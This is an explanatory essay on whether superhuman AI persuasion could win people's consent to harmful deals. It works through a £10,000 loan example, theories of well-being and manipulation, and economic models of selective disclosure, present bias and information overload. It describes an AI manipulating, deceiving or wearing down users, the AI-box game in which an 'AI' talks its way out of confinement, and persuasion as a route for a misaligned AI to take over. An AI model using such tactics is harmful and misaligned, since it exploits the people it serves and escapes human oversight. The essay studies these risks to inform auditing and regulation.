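# Whether superhuman AI persuasion could lead people to accept deals against their own long-term interests

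## What the question asks: from a conversation to a harmful deal

AI persuasion is the use of an AI system to change what people believe, want or do by communicating with them. Research on it has mostly concerned opinions, such as whether a chatbot can change someone's view of a policy. Agreements raise a further question because they can take a person's money or limit their freedom long after the conversation ends. For example, an AI sales agent might message someone and offer them £10,000 today in return for £1,500 a year over the next 15 years. The person asks some questions and accepts after a 15-minute chat. The payments will total £22,500, but whether the deal is bad depends on the person's needs and what other loans they could have got.

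A deal here is any arrangement in which a person agrees to give something up, or take on a duty, in return for something. A harmful deal leaves the person worse off over time than refusing it would have. The loan is a small example. A public might make a much larger deal of the same kind by giving an AI system, or the company that owns it, control over property or government in exchange for benefits that start immediately.

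Many of the deals an AI proposes could be good for the people who accept them. Binder (2026) argues in *Persuasion as Market Making* that the easiest way to persuade people to do something is to find an action that is in their interest and show them the evidence. Binder compares this to the work of a market maker, who profits from trades that benefit both buyers and sellers, and thinks AI systems could become superhumanly good at it. A high acceptance rate therefore proves little by itself. An agent that closes ten times as many loans as a human salesperson may have found ten times as many people whom the loan suits. Or its operator may earn a commission on every loan, in which case nothing in the agent's instructions favours people whom the loan suits over anyone else.

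### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Persuasion in the broad sense covers both fair and unfair means. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, uses the word only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats manipulation as separate. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, by Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), treats manipulation as a kind of persuasion. The broad sense has a practical advantage, because an experiment that records only whether people changed their minds can't show whether fair or unfair means changed them.

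Akbulut and colleagues define rational persuasion as relying on open goals, relevant facts and sound reasons, while leaving the person room to reflect. They define manipulation as deliberately bypassing or weakening a person's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a known bias. A loan agent is persuading rationally if it shows the payment schedule beside a bank's rates, but manipulating if it falsely says the offer expires in ten minutes.

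Philosophers have not settled what such tactics have in common. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) groups the main theories into three families: manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, and as pressure. Each has trouble with some clear case. Nagging involves no trick and is obvious to the person being nagged, so it doesn't fit the trickery view or the view that manipulation must be hidden. A theory based on pressure alone misses quiet misdirection. Any count of how often an AI system manipulates people therefore depends on a choice of definition that is open to dispute.

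Deception has a firmer definition. The same encyclopedia's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* gives the traditional account, in which to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver knows or believes to be false. A person can also deceive with what philosophers call a palter, a true statement that implies a falsehood. The loan agent could truthfully write that the contract contains no interest rate, because it lists only the yearly payments, and leave the person thinking that the loan is cheap.

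Coercion works by force or threats. Kiener explains in the encyclopedia entry *Coercion* that a threat proposes to make someone worse off if they refuse, while an offer proposes to make them better off if they accept. The £10,000 is an offer, but the agent would be making a threat if it added that it would tell the person's employer about their debts unless they accepted. Some philosophers hold that an offer can also coerce when the person has no acceptable alternative, such as a tenant who will be evicted this week without the cash.

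A person can also be manipulated into a loan that serves them well, or take a ruinous one after an honest pitch. Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm, the wrong done to a person by subverting their judgement, from outcome harm, which arises only if the attempt succeeds and the change goes against the person's interests. In their tests, the frequency of manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether people changed their minds or their behaviour. Looking for manipulation in transcripts is therefore a poor substitute for examining what people agreed to.

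### What would count as superhuman

Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, divides persuasive ability into four rough tiers in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (2026). The lowest is the median human. The second is the median professional at their own task, such as a salesperson making sales or a diplomat negotiating. The third is peak human ability, such as Zhou Enlai's in diplomacy or Bill Clinton's in talking politics in person. The highest is superhuman persuasion, which is meaningfully better than peak human ability on several important dimensions.

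The top tier is demanding, but in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch says that it doesn't require hypnosis or a string of words that hijacks a mind the way a software exploit hijacks a program. Linch's broad idea of persuasion includes long relationships, mass campaigns and changes in what people think everyone else believes, but excludes crude force and crude payment. This exclusion matters for deals because an agent that gets a signature by raising its offer from £10,000 to £30,000 has improved the terms, and its skill at persuasion may be ordinary.

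Writers who agree on the evidence still rate current AI systems differently. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, calls frontier AI superhuman "on paper" because it has beaten the best persuaders researchers could recruit. Linch puts AI systems of mid-2026 between the expert and peak tiers in the laboratory, but only between the median human and the median professional in the real world, partly because persuasion-heavy industries have adopted AI no faster than other white-collar work. The two ratings differ largely because Tadepalli bases the label on experiments, mostly single text conversations, whereas Linch requires AI to outperform the very best people across several kinds of influence. By Linch's standard, superhuman persuasion has not arrived, so the question about harmful deals is partly about the future.

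### Where the worry came from

An early version of the worry was that an AI could talk its way out of confinement. Some people had proposed keeping a powerful AI on sealed hardware, with a single text channel to its programmers. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that "Humans are not secure", and in 2002 he offered sceptics a test in which he would play the AI and the sceptic would play its gatekeeper. They would talk in private for at least two hours, and a gatekeeper who held out would receive a small payment. Nathan Russell played in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, winning one and losing two.

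These games are weak evidence. A human played the AI, and the players agreed to keep everything but the outcome secret. In 2002 Yudkowsky said he would play only against people who favoured confining an AI and said they could not imagine giving in. He relaxed this policy for the three later games, whose gatekeepers seemed to him merely curious. On the 2002 page he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Still, the game has the form of a deal. Under the rules he wrote after the second test, the person playing the AI could not offer real money or favours, but the fictional AI could promise anything in return for its release, including a cure for cancer.

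The idea reached a much larger audience on 25 October 2023, when Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted that he expected AI to be capable of superhuman persuasion well before it was superhuman at general intelligence, and that this might lead to "some very strange outcomes". He offered no evidence in the post, which the University of Birmingham's *Super-persuasive AI* reproduces. Two years later, he had become more worried about AI systems persuading people by accident than about a deliberate takeover, according to the programme notes for Conversations with Tyler's *Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence* (2025).

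Large experiments followed. In one, described in *How do AI models persuade?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and academic colleagues tested 19 models on more than 700 political issues with over 76,000 participants. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) then found in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* that AI systems beat expert human persuaders in text conversations. Tadepalli accepts those findings but reports no sign of matching effects outside the laboratory. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the risks could rise sharply as developers train systems further and people come to depend on them, or level off because of real-world complications.

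### Six conditions

A conversation with an AI leads to lasting harm only if six things happen. The AI has to reach the person, and the person has to engage with it. Their beliefs or wants must shift, and the shift must change a choice that requires giving up real money, time or rights. That choice must be binding. Finally, the deal must do harm that lasts beyond any chance to undo it.

With the loan, each step can fail for ordinary reasons. The message may land in a spam folder. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that verification systems control access to many of the places where an AI might reach its targets, and that their own conversations, which lasted a median of 14 minutes, would be hard to reproduce outside a paid survey. A person who reads the pitch may find it convincing and still not sign. The same researchers note from earlier work that effects on attitudes and effects on behaviour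 can be uncorrelated. Where the law provides a cooling-off period, a customer who has signed can still cancel without penalty during that time.

People's enthusiasm after a persuasive chat tends to fade, but the last condition requires it to last only until the right to cancel runs out. After that, the contract binds them for the next 15 years.

Some invented numbers show how the conditions combine. Suppose an operator aims the loan agent at a million people who would not otherwise have taken such a loan and would all be worse off for accepting it. Each share in the table applies only to the people remaining after the row above.

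| Condition | Share who pass | People left |
|---|---|---|
| The AI reaches the person | 50% | 500,000 |
| The person engages | 20% | 100,000 |
| Beliefs or wants shift | 30% | 30,000 |
| The shift changes a costly choice | 20% | 6,000 |
| The choice binds | 50% | 3,000 |
| The harm outlasts any chance to undo it | 50% | 1,500 |

The campaign harms 1,500 people, or 0.15% of its targets. If the agent were a perfect persuader, so that everyone who talked to it ended up wanting the loan, the total would rise to 5,000, because the other five conditions would still limit it. A cancellation rule that cut the share of binding contracts from 50% to 5% would reduce the original total to 150. On these numbers, the legal rule matters more than a large increase in persuasive skill.

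That conclusion assumes that skill affects only one step. A better persuader might also be better company, which would raise engagement, and might be better at getting people to sign a deal they like. If greater skill doubled the shares for engagement, shifted wants and costly choices together, the number harmed would rise eightfold, to 12,000. A better persuader could also affect the final row by talking customers out of cancelling. The following sections replace the invented shares with evidence.

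The AI-box game tested only part of this chain. Yudkowsky's rules required the gatekeeper to keep talking and gave that one person sole power over the release, so reach and engagement were guaranteed, and the game ended with the decision. It tested whether talk could weaken a person's resolve enough to change a choice that cost them $10 or $20.

### Whose aims the persuasion serves

Lawyers and economists call the party an agent acts for the "principal". A persuasive AI could act for any of three kinds of principal, and the conditions apply differently to each.

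A seller or fraudster wants money from particular people. An honest lender needs an enforceable contract, which gives courts and regulators somebody to pursue, but a fraudster doesn't, because a victim may have no way to recover money once it has left the account. Hackenburg and colleagues observe that a shortage of human workers has historically been one limit on scams and targeted influence campaigns, and AI could relieve that shortage.

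Companies and states that use AI to persuade the public can often reach people through an app or public service they already use every day. The deal might be a change of terms that hands over personal data, or a constitutional amendment put to a vote. If the amendment passes, it also binds the people who saw through the campaign and voted no. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that even if every campaigner had equal access to the best AI systems, the firms that build them could still favor one side by deciding which positions their models will argue for.

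The third possible principal is an AI system with aims its developers did not intend. Such a system might need to persuade only one official to approve a contract, or one auditor to pass it as safe, rather than a million customers. Linch regards superhuman persuasion as a key capability in many of the earliest routes to an AI takeover. The mechanism, as Tadepalli describes it, is that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it can act in the world by itself.

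AI can also persuade people without anyone intending it to. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early academic paper on the subject, gives the example of Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was assigned in 2022 to check whether the chatbot LaMDA used discriminatory language. He became convinced that LaMDA was sentient, though Google had never meant it to produce that belief. The paper therefore defines AI persuasion without requiring intent. Under that definition, it would count as persuasion if a loan agent whose training rewarded completed sales learned to press hardest on people in financial distress, even though nobody at the lender had asked for that.

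## Deciding whether a deal is against a person's long-term interests

Economists would start with the money when judging whether the £10,000 loan leaves the borrower worse off. Philosophers have mostly asked instead what the borrower wants, or would want with more knowledge. These approaches lead to the same answer in simple cases, but to different answers when the persuader has also changed what the borrower cares about.

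### What the payments are worth today

The borrower in the £10,000 deal is in effect selling £1,500 a year of future income for 15 years. Money due later is worth less than money in hand, which can earn interest in the meantime. The present value of a future payment is the sum that would grow into it if someone invested that sum now. At 3% a year, £1,456 grows into £1,500 in one year, so the first payment, due a year after signing, has a present value of £1,456. The fifteenth has a present value of only £963. All 15 together come to

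£1,500 × (1 − 1.03⁻¹⁵) ÷ 0.03 ≈ £17,907.

The borrower gives up income worth about £17,907 in return for £10,000, and so loses about £7,907.

This result depends heavily on the interest rate. The right rate for a particular borrower is roughly what they would pay to borrow elsewhere or, if they have savings, what those savings earn.

| Yearly rate | Present value of the 15 payments | Borrower's gain or loss |
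|---|---|---|
| 3% | £17,907 | −£7,907 |
| 8% | £12,839 | −£2,839 |
| 12.4% | about £10,000 | about zero |
| 25% | £5,789 | +£4,211 |

Someone who owes £10,000 on a credit card at 25%, and can't borrow more cheaply, belongs in the last row. Interest on the card is £2,500 a year, so the debt would keep growing if they paid £1,500 a year, but the same payments would clear the loan in 15 years.

A short life expectancy can also make the deal reasonable, provided the contract ends the payments at death. A borrower who lives for five more years makes five payments, worth about £6,870 today at a 3% discount rate, and gains about £3,130. The borrower loses money only if they live long enough to make the eighth payment. If the lender can collect the rest from the estate, the heirs bear the cost, which matters to a borrower who hoped to leave them something.

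This test is useful because anyone can check the arithmetic, but it leaves out what the money is for. A borrower might reasonably lose £7,907 on paper to avoid an eviction or to train for a better job. An observer also cannot infer the right rate from the borrower's eagerness, because eagerness may only reflect present bias, the extra weight people give to the present over any later time.

### What a better-informed borrower would want

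According to desire theories of well-being, a person's well-being consists in getting what they want. The simplest version gives the wrong answer when someone wants a thing only because they don't know enough about it. Heathwood's *Desire-Fulfillment Theory* gives the example of someone who is dying for a slice of cherry pie and doesn't know that they have developed a severe allergy to cherries. The standard revision is to count only what the person would want if they knew and vividly appreciated all the facts. By this test, the loan would be bad for a borrower who wants it only because they don't know that a bank would lend them £10,000 at 8%, which works out at about £1,168 a year instead of £1,500.

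Heathwood prefers a reply that doesn't require imagining a better-informed person. Eating the pie satisfies one desire but frustrates many later ones, such as the desire not to feel sick. Similarly, the loan satisfies a desire for cash this week but may frustrate 15 years of desires for things that £1,500 a year would have bought.

The informed version has its own problem, because people with full information may have different tastes. The philosopher James Griffin pointed out that he might love caviar if he had educated his palate, but that giving him caviar now would do him no favour. Many philosophers therefore ask what the informed self would want for the actual, uninformed self. But the informed self might despise the uninformed one and wish it ill, and if we stipulate that it wants only what is good for the person, the definition becomes circular.

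Norlin (1995), in *Review of "Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good"*, summarises two deeper objections from the philosopher Connie Rosati. First, people may not care what their informed selves want. A tactless person's informed self would need empathy to understand how much that person hurts their friends, but the actual person may lack empathy and so be unmoved by the advice. Second, Rosati doubted that such an advisor could exist. Anyone who could fully appreciate both a sympathetic life and an obtuse one would need a character so changeable that they would have no stable point of view from which to prefer either. Norlin replies that these objections apply only to theories that require knowledge of everything. A theory that asks what a person would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing might avoid both objections.

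Rosati's objections matter little for a loan, because the missing facts are mostly interest rates and contract terms, and learning them doesn't make the borrower a different person. The objections matter more for deals that would change a person's whole way of life.

### What the borrower would endorse on reflection

Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, proposes a more practical standard, which is what a person would recommend for themselves in their actual circumstances after considering the choice under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, the person has been presented with all the publicly available information relevant to the choice and has had enough time to think for a choice of that difficulty. Tarsney doesn't assume that the person reasons well or draws the right conclusions.

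Researchers could approximate this in an experiment by recording what borrowers choose without the AI and after talking to it. They could then give the borrowers the bank's rates and a week to think, and ask what they endorse. Tarsney estimates that evaluating a single model this way would take at least thousands of hours of human work.

One objection is that a careless borrower may study the figures for a week and still endorse a ruinous loan. Tarsney accepts this possibility because someone would have to decide what is rational or good for the borrower in order to overrule them, and Tarsney doesn't want AI developers or regulators to build their own answers into AI systems.

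### Later regret and lists of goods

Another test is to ask the borrower 15 years later whether they regret the deal. By then they will have lived with the payments, which no adviser had done at the time of signing. But people often regret sensible decisions that turned out badly. A borrower with a sound plan for a café may regret the loan because a flood closed the street. The answer can also depend on when someone asks. The borrower might be delighted in year one, resentful in year nine and indifferent once the payments stop.

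Heathwood's discussion of changing desires shows how hard it is to decide which of these feelings should count. Suppose someone wants for years to go skydiving on their 40th birthday, but dreads it when the day comes. It seems better for them to stay on the ground. The philosopher R. M. Hare would count only what people want at each moment for that moment, which gives the right answer here but excludes later regret. But Heathwood suggests that if the person then spent years wishing they had jumped, forcing themselves to do it might have been in their interest.

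Other philosophers reject the idea that a person's good depends entirely on their attitudes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* calls their views objective list theories, because they list things that are good for people, such as knowledge or friendship. One argument for them involves an orphan who has trained as a monk since early childhood. He could leave to work as a cook or gardener, but he has no conception of either life and chooses to stay. He gets what he wants, yet his life might go better outside. On these views, the same financial loss can also be worse for one borrower than for another. Two borrowers might both lose £7,907, but one spends the £10,000 on a degree, while the other has to work weekend shifts for 15 years and loses touch with their friends.

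Critics object that such lists are elitist because they imply something can be good for people who neither want nor enjoy it. Some philosophers respond by counting the goods on the list only when the person also wants or enjoys them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that a theory could be both elitist and true, and that judging a choice to be bad for someone doesn't by itself justify interfering with it. A list can even include autonomy, meaning living one's own life for oneself. Deciding what belongs on the list is still difficult, since philosophers have only their considered judgement to go on.

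For a borrower with savings at 3% and no urgent need, all these tests would probably count against the loan.

### When persuasion changes what the borrower values

Suppose the agent has been the borrower's daily companion for months and has convinced them that saving is timid and that travelling now is worth more than security later. The deal would have appalled them before they knew the agent, but now they take the £10,000, spend it on a long trip, make the payments for 15 years and never regret it.

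A thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit shows why a lack of regret may not prove that a deal was in someone's interests. He imagines offering to addict someone to a drug that gives no pleasure but makes them wake each morning with a strong desire for another dose, which he will always supply. If well-being is just the sum of satisfied desires, they should accept, but Parfit expects that few people would. He concludes that well-being depends on what people want for their lives as a whole. This standard rules out the drug deal, but an AI companion with months to influence someone could change those wider preferences too.

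Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) studied this problem formally in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. Developers usually model a person's preferences as a fixed scoring of outcomes, called a reward function, and train the AI to achieve a high total score. Their model lets the scoring change over time, partly because of what the AI does. In one example, an AI can repeatedly show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob initially scores an exposure at −100, but the first one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores each later exposure at +100. Suppose the AI is trained to maximise Bob's total score, with each exposure scored by his preferences at the time. The total is −100 after the first exposure, zero after the second and positive from the third, so if the AI plans more than two steps ahead, its best policy is always to convert him.

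No policy is best by the standards of both versions of Bob, so someone has to choose whose standards to use. Carroll and colleagues compare eight proposals, six of which are in effect choices of whose judgement counts. The table applies them to the borrower who has come to love travel.

| Whose judgement counts | Is the loan acceptable? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The borrower before the persuasion | No | It can lock people into values they would have had good reason to leave behind |
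| The borrower at each moment | Yes, if later contentment outweighs early reluctance | It rewards a persuader for making people easy to please |
| The borrower at the end | Yes | It permits any influence that leaves the person content |
| The person the borrower would have become without the AI | Only if they would have come to love travel anyway | It gives up on changes for the better that an AI could bring about |
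| An ideal set of values that someone picks as correct | Depends on the set | People disagree about which set is correct |
| Earlier and later selves together, each comparing the loan with no loan | No | It may rule out almost everything |

The other two proposals restrict the AI directly, by forbidding it to influence people's values at all or by having it look only one step ahead. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight proposals either encourages undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical.

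Siding with the earlier self, which the AI had not yet influenced, can leave the person unhappy. Carroll and colleagues illustrate this by adapting another of Parfit's examples. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate being one. An assistant that served only his original ambition would persuade him to become a poet and then to remain one, despite his unhappiness. Good influence can also have the same formal structure as bad influence. A teacher who gives a reluctant pupil a lasting love of music overrides the pupil's earlier self just as the AI overrides Bob's, and few people would object to the teacher's influence.

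The teacher and the loan agent differ mainly in how they change a person's preferences. If the borrower came to love travel by taking trips and thinking about them, their later view of the deal deserves serious weight. Their later contentment deserves much less weight if it depends on the agent's false claim that their savings would soon be worthless. When a person's earlier and later preferences conflict, judging the deal therefore requires considering how the preferences changed as well as what they were before and after.

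### A bad deal is different from defective consent

Consent is defective when it lacks its usual moral or legal force because of how someone obtained it. Suppose the agent falsely tells the credit-card debtor that the offer expires in ten minutes, and the debtor signs in a hurry. The debtor gains £4,211, but their consent is defective. A borrower with savings at 3% who reads an honest payment schedule and signs on a whim loses £7,907, even though the agent obtained their consent properly.

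The two problems call for different responses. The debtor has a complaint against the lender even though the loan helped them, and could reasonably ask for a chance to reconsider. The impulsive borrower may need advice, but cancelling the loan against their will would override a free choice.

The view that manipulation undermines consent is widespread in medical ethics but hard to apply, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on manipulation. Patients seem more likely to choose an operation if the surgeon describes a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and philosophers dispute whether a surgeon who exploits this is manipulating them. The philosopher Sarah Buss questions whether manipulation undermines autonomy, arguing that a manipulated person still makes their own choice. A natural reply is that false beliefs make people worse at achieving the goals they have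 chosen. The debtor in a hurry chose to sign without comparing other lenders, but might have compared them if they had known the offer would still be there the next day.

### Too many true facts to weigh

An AI that never lies presents a harder case. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of checkable factual claims a persuader makes in a conversation could account for much of AI's advantage over human persuaders. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number, which suggests that claims persuade whether or not they are true. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies (2026)* reports that an AI instructed to use only accurate information still increased belief in conspiracy theories, though less than it did without that instruction. It apparently did so by emphasising suggestive facts and leaving out context.

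Now suppose the loan agent sends the borrower 200 true statements in 15 minutes. They cover inflation, the pleasures of travel and the experiences of satisfied customers. The payment schedule comes after 140 of them. The borrower can't weigh them all and signs the loan agreement.

On a strict reading of the view that manipulation bypasses reason, this isn't manipulation, because the borrower is reading and thinking throughout. In an influential version of the view, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which works in a way that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. Whether the 200 facts qualify depends on why they persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues list three possible explanations, which they can't distinguish with their data. Each claim may add a little to the case, so that the borrower is responding to reasons.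 A long list may be more likely to include the argument that a particular person finds most convincing, which is also fairly open influence. Or people may treat the number of arguments as a sign that the case is strong. The borrower would then be swayed by quantity while believing they are responding to the content, which looks like hidden influence.

Under the third explanation, the case would also come close to the definition in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI (2024)*, which covers AI output likely to change people's choices by exploiting mental shortcuts in ways that weaken their decision-making.

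Accounts that treat manipulation as trickery don't need to settle this psychological question. Robert Noggle argued in 1996 that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. Attention has such a standard too, and people fall short of it when they attend too much to what matters less. An agent that surrounds the payment schedule with 199 less important facts can therefore trick the borrower without causing any false beliefs. However, *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation* (Werner, 2024) describes Noggle's definition as covering only intentional influence, and philosophers disagree about whether AI systems have intentions. Michael Klenk offers a way around this problem by defining manipulation as influence exerted without regard to whether it reveals good reasons to the person. That definition would fit an agent whose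 developers rewarded it for getting signatures and never checked whether borrowers understood the terms.

Pressure accounts grew out of cases such as a doctor who makes clear they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The 200 facts contain no such threat, but they may wear the borrower down until they sign. In 2025 Noggle tried to unite trickery and pressure by arguing that both work by inducing a mistake. Trickery induces a faulty belief, emotion or pattern of attention, while pressure induces people to act against their better judgement. A borrower who thinks the loan is a bad idea but signs to end the conversation has made the mistake that pressure induces. Critics doubt that all pressure works this way.

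Tarsney avoids questions about the AI's intentions by calling a statement manipulative if it tends to lead people away from the choice they would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Those conditions include a great deal of information, so the problem with the agent's pitch can't be the number of facts in it. The borrower lacked time and any relevant facts that the agent left out. By this standard, the pitch manipulates the borrower whose savings earn 3% if they would refuse the deal after a week with the full figures.

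But Tarsney's standard depends on what people end up choosing, not on how they came to choose it, so it can miss flawed consent to a good deal. If the credit-card debtor signed the same contract out of exhaustion but would have endorsed it after a week's thought, Tarsney's definition wouldn't count the pitch as manipulative. Noggle's would if the debtor signed against their own judgement at the time.

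## How persuasion can win consent to a harmful deal

A seller can get people to sign deals that harm them in at least five ways: by choosing which facts they see, offering cash now in return for payments later, making more claims than they can check, exploiting their trust, and approaching the right person at the right moment. Human salespeople already do all of these. AI could do them more cheaply and for longer, and fit the pitch to each customer.

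### Choosing which facts to show

In *Bayesian Persuasion* (2011), Kamenica and Gentzkow asked whether anyone could persuade a listener who reasons perfectly and knows the persuader's motives. In their example, a prosecutor who wants as many convictions as possible tries to persuade a judge who wants to convict only the guilty. The law makes the prosecutor report every result honestly, but the prosecutor decides which tests to order and which witnesses to call. This choice alone doubles the conviction rate.

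The same numbers apply to a seller. Suppose 30 of every 100 deals are good for the customer. The customer gains 1 point by signing a good deal, loses 1 point by signing a bad one, and gains or loses nothing by refusing. A customer who can't tell the deals apart refuses them all, because each has only a 30% chance of being good and they need at least 50% to sign. If the seller revealed everything, the customer would sign only the 30 good ones.

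The seller does better with a deliberately imprecise test. Every good deal passes it, and each bad deal passes with probability 3/7, so 30 good deals pass along with 30 of the 70 bad ones. A deal that passes therefore has a 50% chance of being good, which is just enough for the customer to sign. The seller gets 60 signatures instead of 30 without lying, even though the customer knows how the test works.

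However eloquent the seller is, this customer will sign at most 60 of 100 deals. Some messages will raise a correct reasoner's estimate that a deal is good and others will lower it, but the estimates must average the 30% they started from. If the customer signs only at 50% or above, they can sign at most 30 ÷ 50 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that their model sets an upper limit on what a persuader can gain from a rational listener through any form of communication. The limit falls as the possible loss grows. If a bad deal lost the customer 4 points, they would need to be 80% sure the deal was good before signing, and the seller could get at most 37.5 signatures per 100 deals.

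With the original payoffs, the 30 gains and 30 losses cancel out, so the customer does no worse on average than by always refusing. But half of the deals they sign are bad, and they miss the 0.3 points per deal that full disclosure would have given them. The average turns negative only if the customer believes every message, because the seller can then call all 100 deals good and the customer will sign them all.

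| What the seller does | How the customer reasons | Deals signed | Average result per deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | Correctly | 0% | 0 |
| Reveals everything | Correctly | 30% | +0.3 |
| Uses the imprecise test | Correctly | 60% | 0 |
| Calls every deal good | Believes every message | 100% | −0.4 |

Choosing which facts to tell customers can therefore leave them worse off on average than refusing every deal would, but only if they also make a mistake, believe a lie, or miss something important because their attention is limited.

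People are often not suspicious enough of what a seller leaves out. A customer who knows that a seller would mention any good news should treat a missing fact as bad news. *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning* describes a 2021 experiment by Jin, Luca and Martin in which people weren't sceptical enough of missing facts, and those supplying the information exploited this by disclosing mainly favourable ones. The participants got no immediate feedback on earlier rounds. Someone who takes out a single 15-year loan is in a similar position, because they have no earlier loans to learn from.

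Cheng and You (2025), in *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, tested whether AI can learn to reveal information strategically. They had language models argue for claims on controversial subjects while another model played the listener. Stronger models changed the listener's views more. Training that rewarded successful persuasion made a small model, with roughly 3 billion parameters, about as persuasive as much larger ones. Forty-five people reviewed transcripts to check that the simulated changes of mind looked reasonable, but these results don't establish how well such a model would persuade a human customer.

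They do suggest that AI makes trial and error easier. An operator could try thousands of selections of true facts and keep whichever sold the most loans, without anyone at the company deciding to hide anything. An auditor could check for this by sending the agent test customers for whom the loan is plainly bad. If the agent mentions cheaper bank loans only to people a bank would turn down, it is selecting facts to sell the loan.

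Tadepalli's *Bayesian Persuasion* brought the model into the discussion of persuasive AI. Real deals fit the model only loosely, because nobody can list every circumstance that might affect a 15-year loan, let alone agree on the odds of each. The 60% limit therefore illustrates the logic and is not a forecast.

### Cash now, payments later

At a 3% interest rate, the payments on the £10,000 loan are worth £17,907 today. Economists often represent present bias by a single weight, β, that multiplies everything after the present. A borrower with a β of 0.5 halves all later amounts, so the payments feel like a cost of about £8,953. Because that is less than £10,000, the borrower signs. The loan seems worth taking at any β below 10,000 ÷ 17,907, or about 0.56.

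A borrower with a β of 0.6 would value the payments at £10,744 and refuse. If an agent could lower that weight to 0.5 for 15 minutes, perhaps by getting the borrower to picture the money already in their account, the borrower would sign. The agent would not have to say anything false about the loan.

Delaying the cash can reveal present bias. Suppose the £10,000 arrives in a year and the payments start a year after that. The borrower now discounts both the cash and the payments by half, so the bias cancels out and they refuse. Someone who signs for cash today but refuses the delayed version may be acting on present bias, or they may have an urgent need, such as rent due on Friday, so whoever runs the test has to ask what the money is for.

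Present-biased people seem to borrow more on their credit cards. *Present-Biased Preferences and Credit Card Borrowing* (2010) reports a field study that measured present bias with choices over real money and matched the results to participants' credit reports and tax returns. Present-biased people were more likely to have card debt and had more of it, after the study controlled for income and access to credit. This is a correlation, and the study didn't involve a persuader.

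People also misjudge how biased they will be later, and firms can design contracts to profit from this. *Contract Design and Self-Control* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2004) analyses the most profitable contracts for customers who only partly understand their own lack of self-control. It covers goods that require effort now for a later benefit, such as gym visits, and goods that people enjoy now and pay for later, such as credit card purchases.

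Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naïvete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, showed that a small misjudgement of one's own self-control can be very expensive. In their model, a lender offers cheap credit to borrowers who repay quickly, with a large penalty for falling behind. For example, with invented figures, a borrower takes £1,000 and can repay either £1,000 next month or £1,900 the month after. Next month they will weight the later bill by a β of 0.5, but when they sign they believe their β is 0.55. They therefore expect the later bill to feel like £1,045, which is more than £1,000, so they plan to pay on time and think the loan is free. When next month comes, the later bill feels like only £950, so they put off paying and owe an extra £900.

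Such borrowers also borrow too much because they underestimate what credit will cost. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that banning large penalties for putting off small repayments can make borrowers better off. Their model does not include default, and they leave open whether borrowers learn from experience.

AI would let a lender write a different contract for every borrower. A more disciplined borrower, whose β is 0.8 but who believes it is 0.85, would pay on time to avoid the £1,900 bill. A £1,200 bill would trap them, because they expect it to feel like £1,020 but it feels like £960 when the time comes. An agent that had talked to both borrowers for months might be able to estimate which bill would trap each of them. A regulator could detect the practice by having borrowers write down, at signing, what they expect to pay in total. If a lender's customers regularly pay much more than they predicted,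 and most of the difference comes from penalties, the lender is probably profiting from their mistakes.

### More claims than anyone can check

Even people who reason well have limited attention. *Attention Manipulation and Information Overload* (Persson, 2013) models a customer who can learn about several topics before deciding but can't study all of them. If the customer would refuse without learning more, the seller wants them to learn, because only new information could change their mind. If the customer already leans towards signing, learning more can only lose the sale, so the seller has a reason to draw attention away from what Persson calls inconvenient topics, which are those that might put the customer off.

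Persson describes three ways a seller can draw a customer's attention away from an inconvenient topic. The seller can raise another topic that interests the customer, bury the inconvenient topic among irrelevant ones if the law requires its disclosure, or make the product itself more complex.

Burying an important claim among many others works when the borrower doesn't know which claims matter. Suppose only the payment schedule would change the borrower's mind, and the borrower has time to check ten claims chosen at random. If the agent makes 20 claims, the borrower has a 50% chance of checking the one about the schedule. If the agent makes 200, the chance is 5%. A borrower who knows to ask for the total repayable can ignore the other 199 claims, so this tactic works best on people who are new to borrowing.

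Even a borrower who knows what to look for can miss the full cost of a complex loan. The lender could replace the £1,500 yearly payment with 15 separate charges of £100, each with its own name and conditions. A borrower who has time to understand only three of them will know of only £300 a year in charges, which may not be enough to deter them. Persson points out that disclosure rules can't solve this problem, because the product itself is hard to understand.

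Competition can make overload worse. In Persson's model, customers benefit at first when it becomes cheaper to send them offers, because they have more to choose from. Then sellers with poorer offers join in, and customers have to read more to find a good one. Eventually they stop screening and pick at random. AI cuts the cost of writing a plausible, personal offer to almost nothing, so it could push some markets to that point even if no seller meant to confuse anyone.

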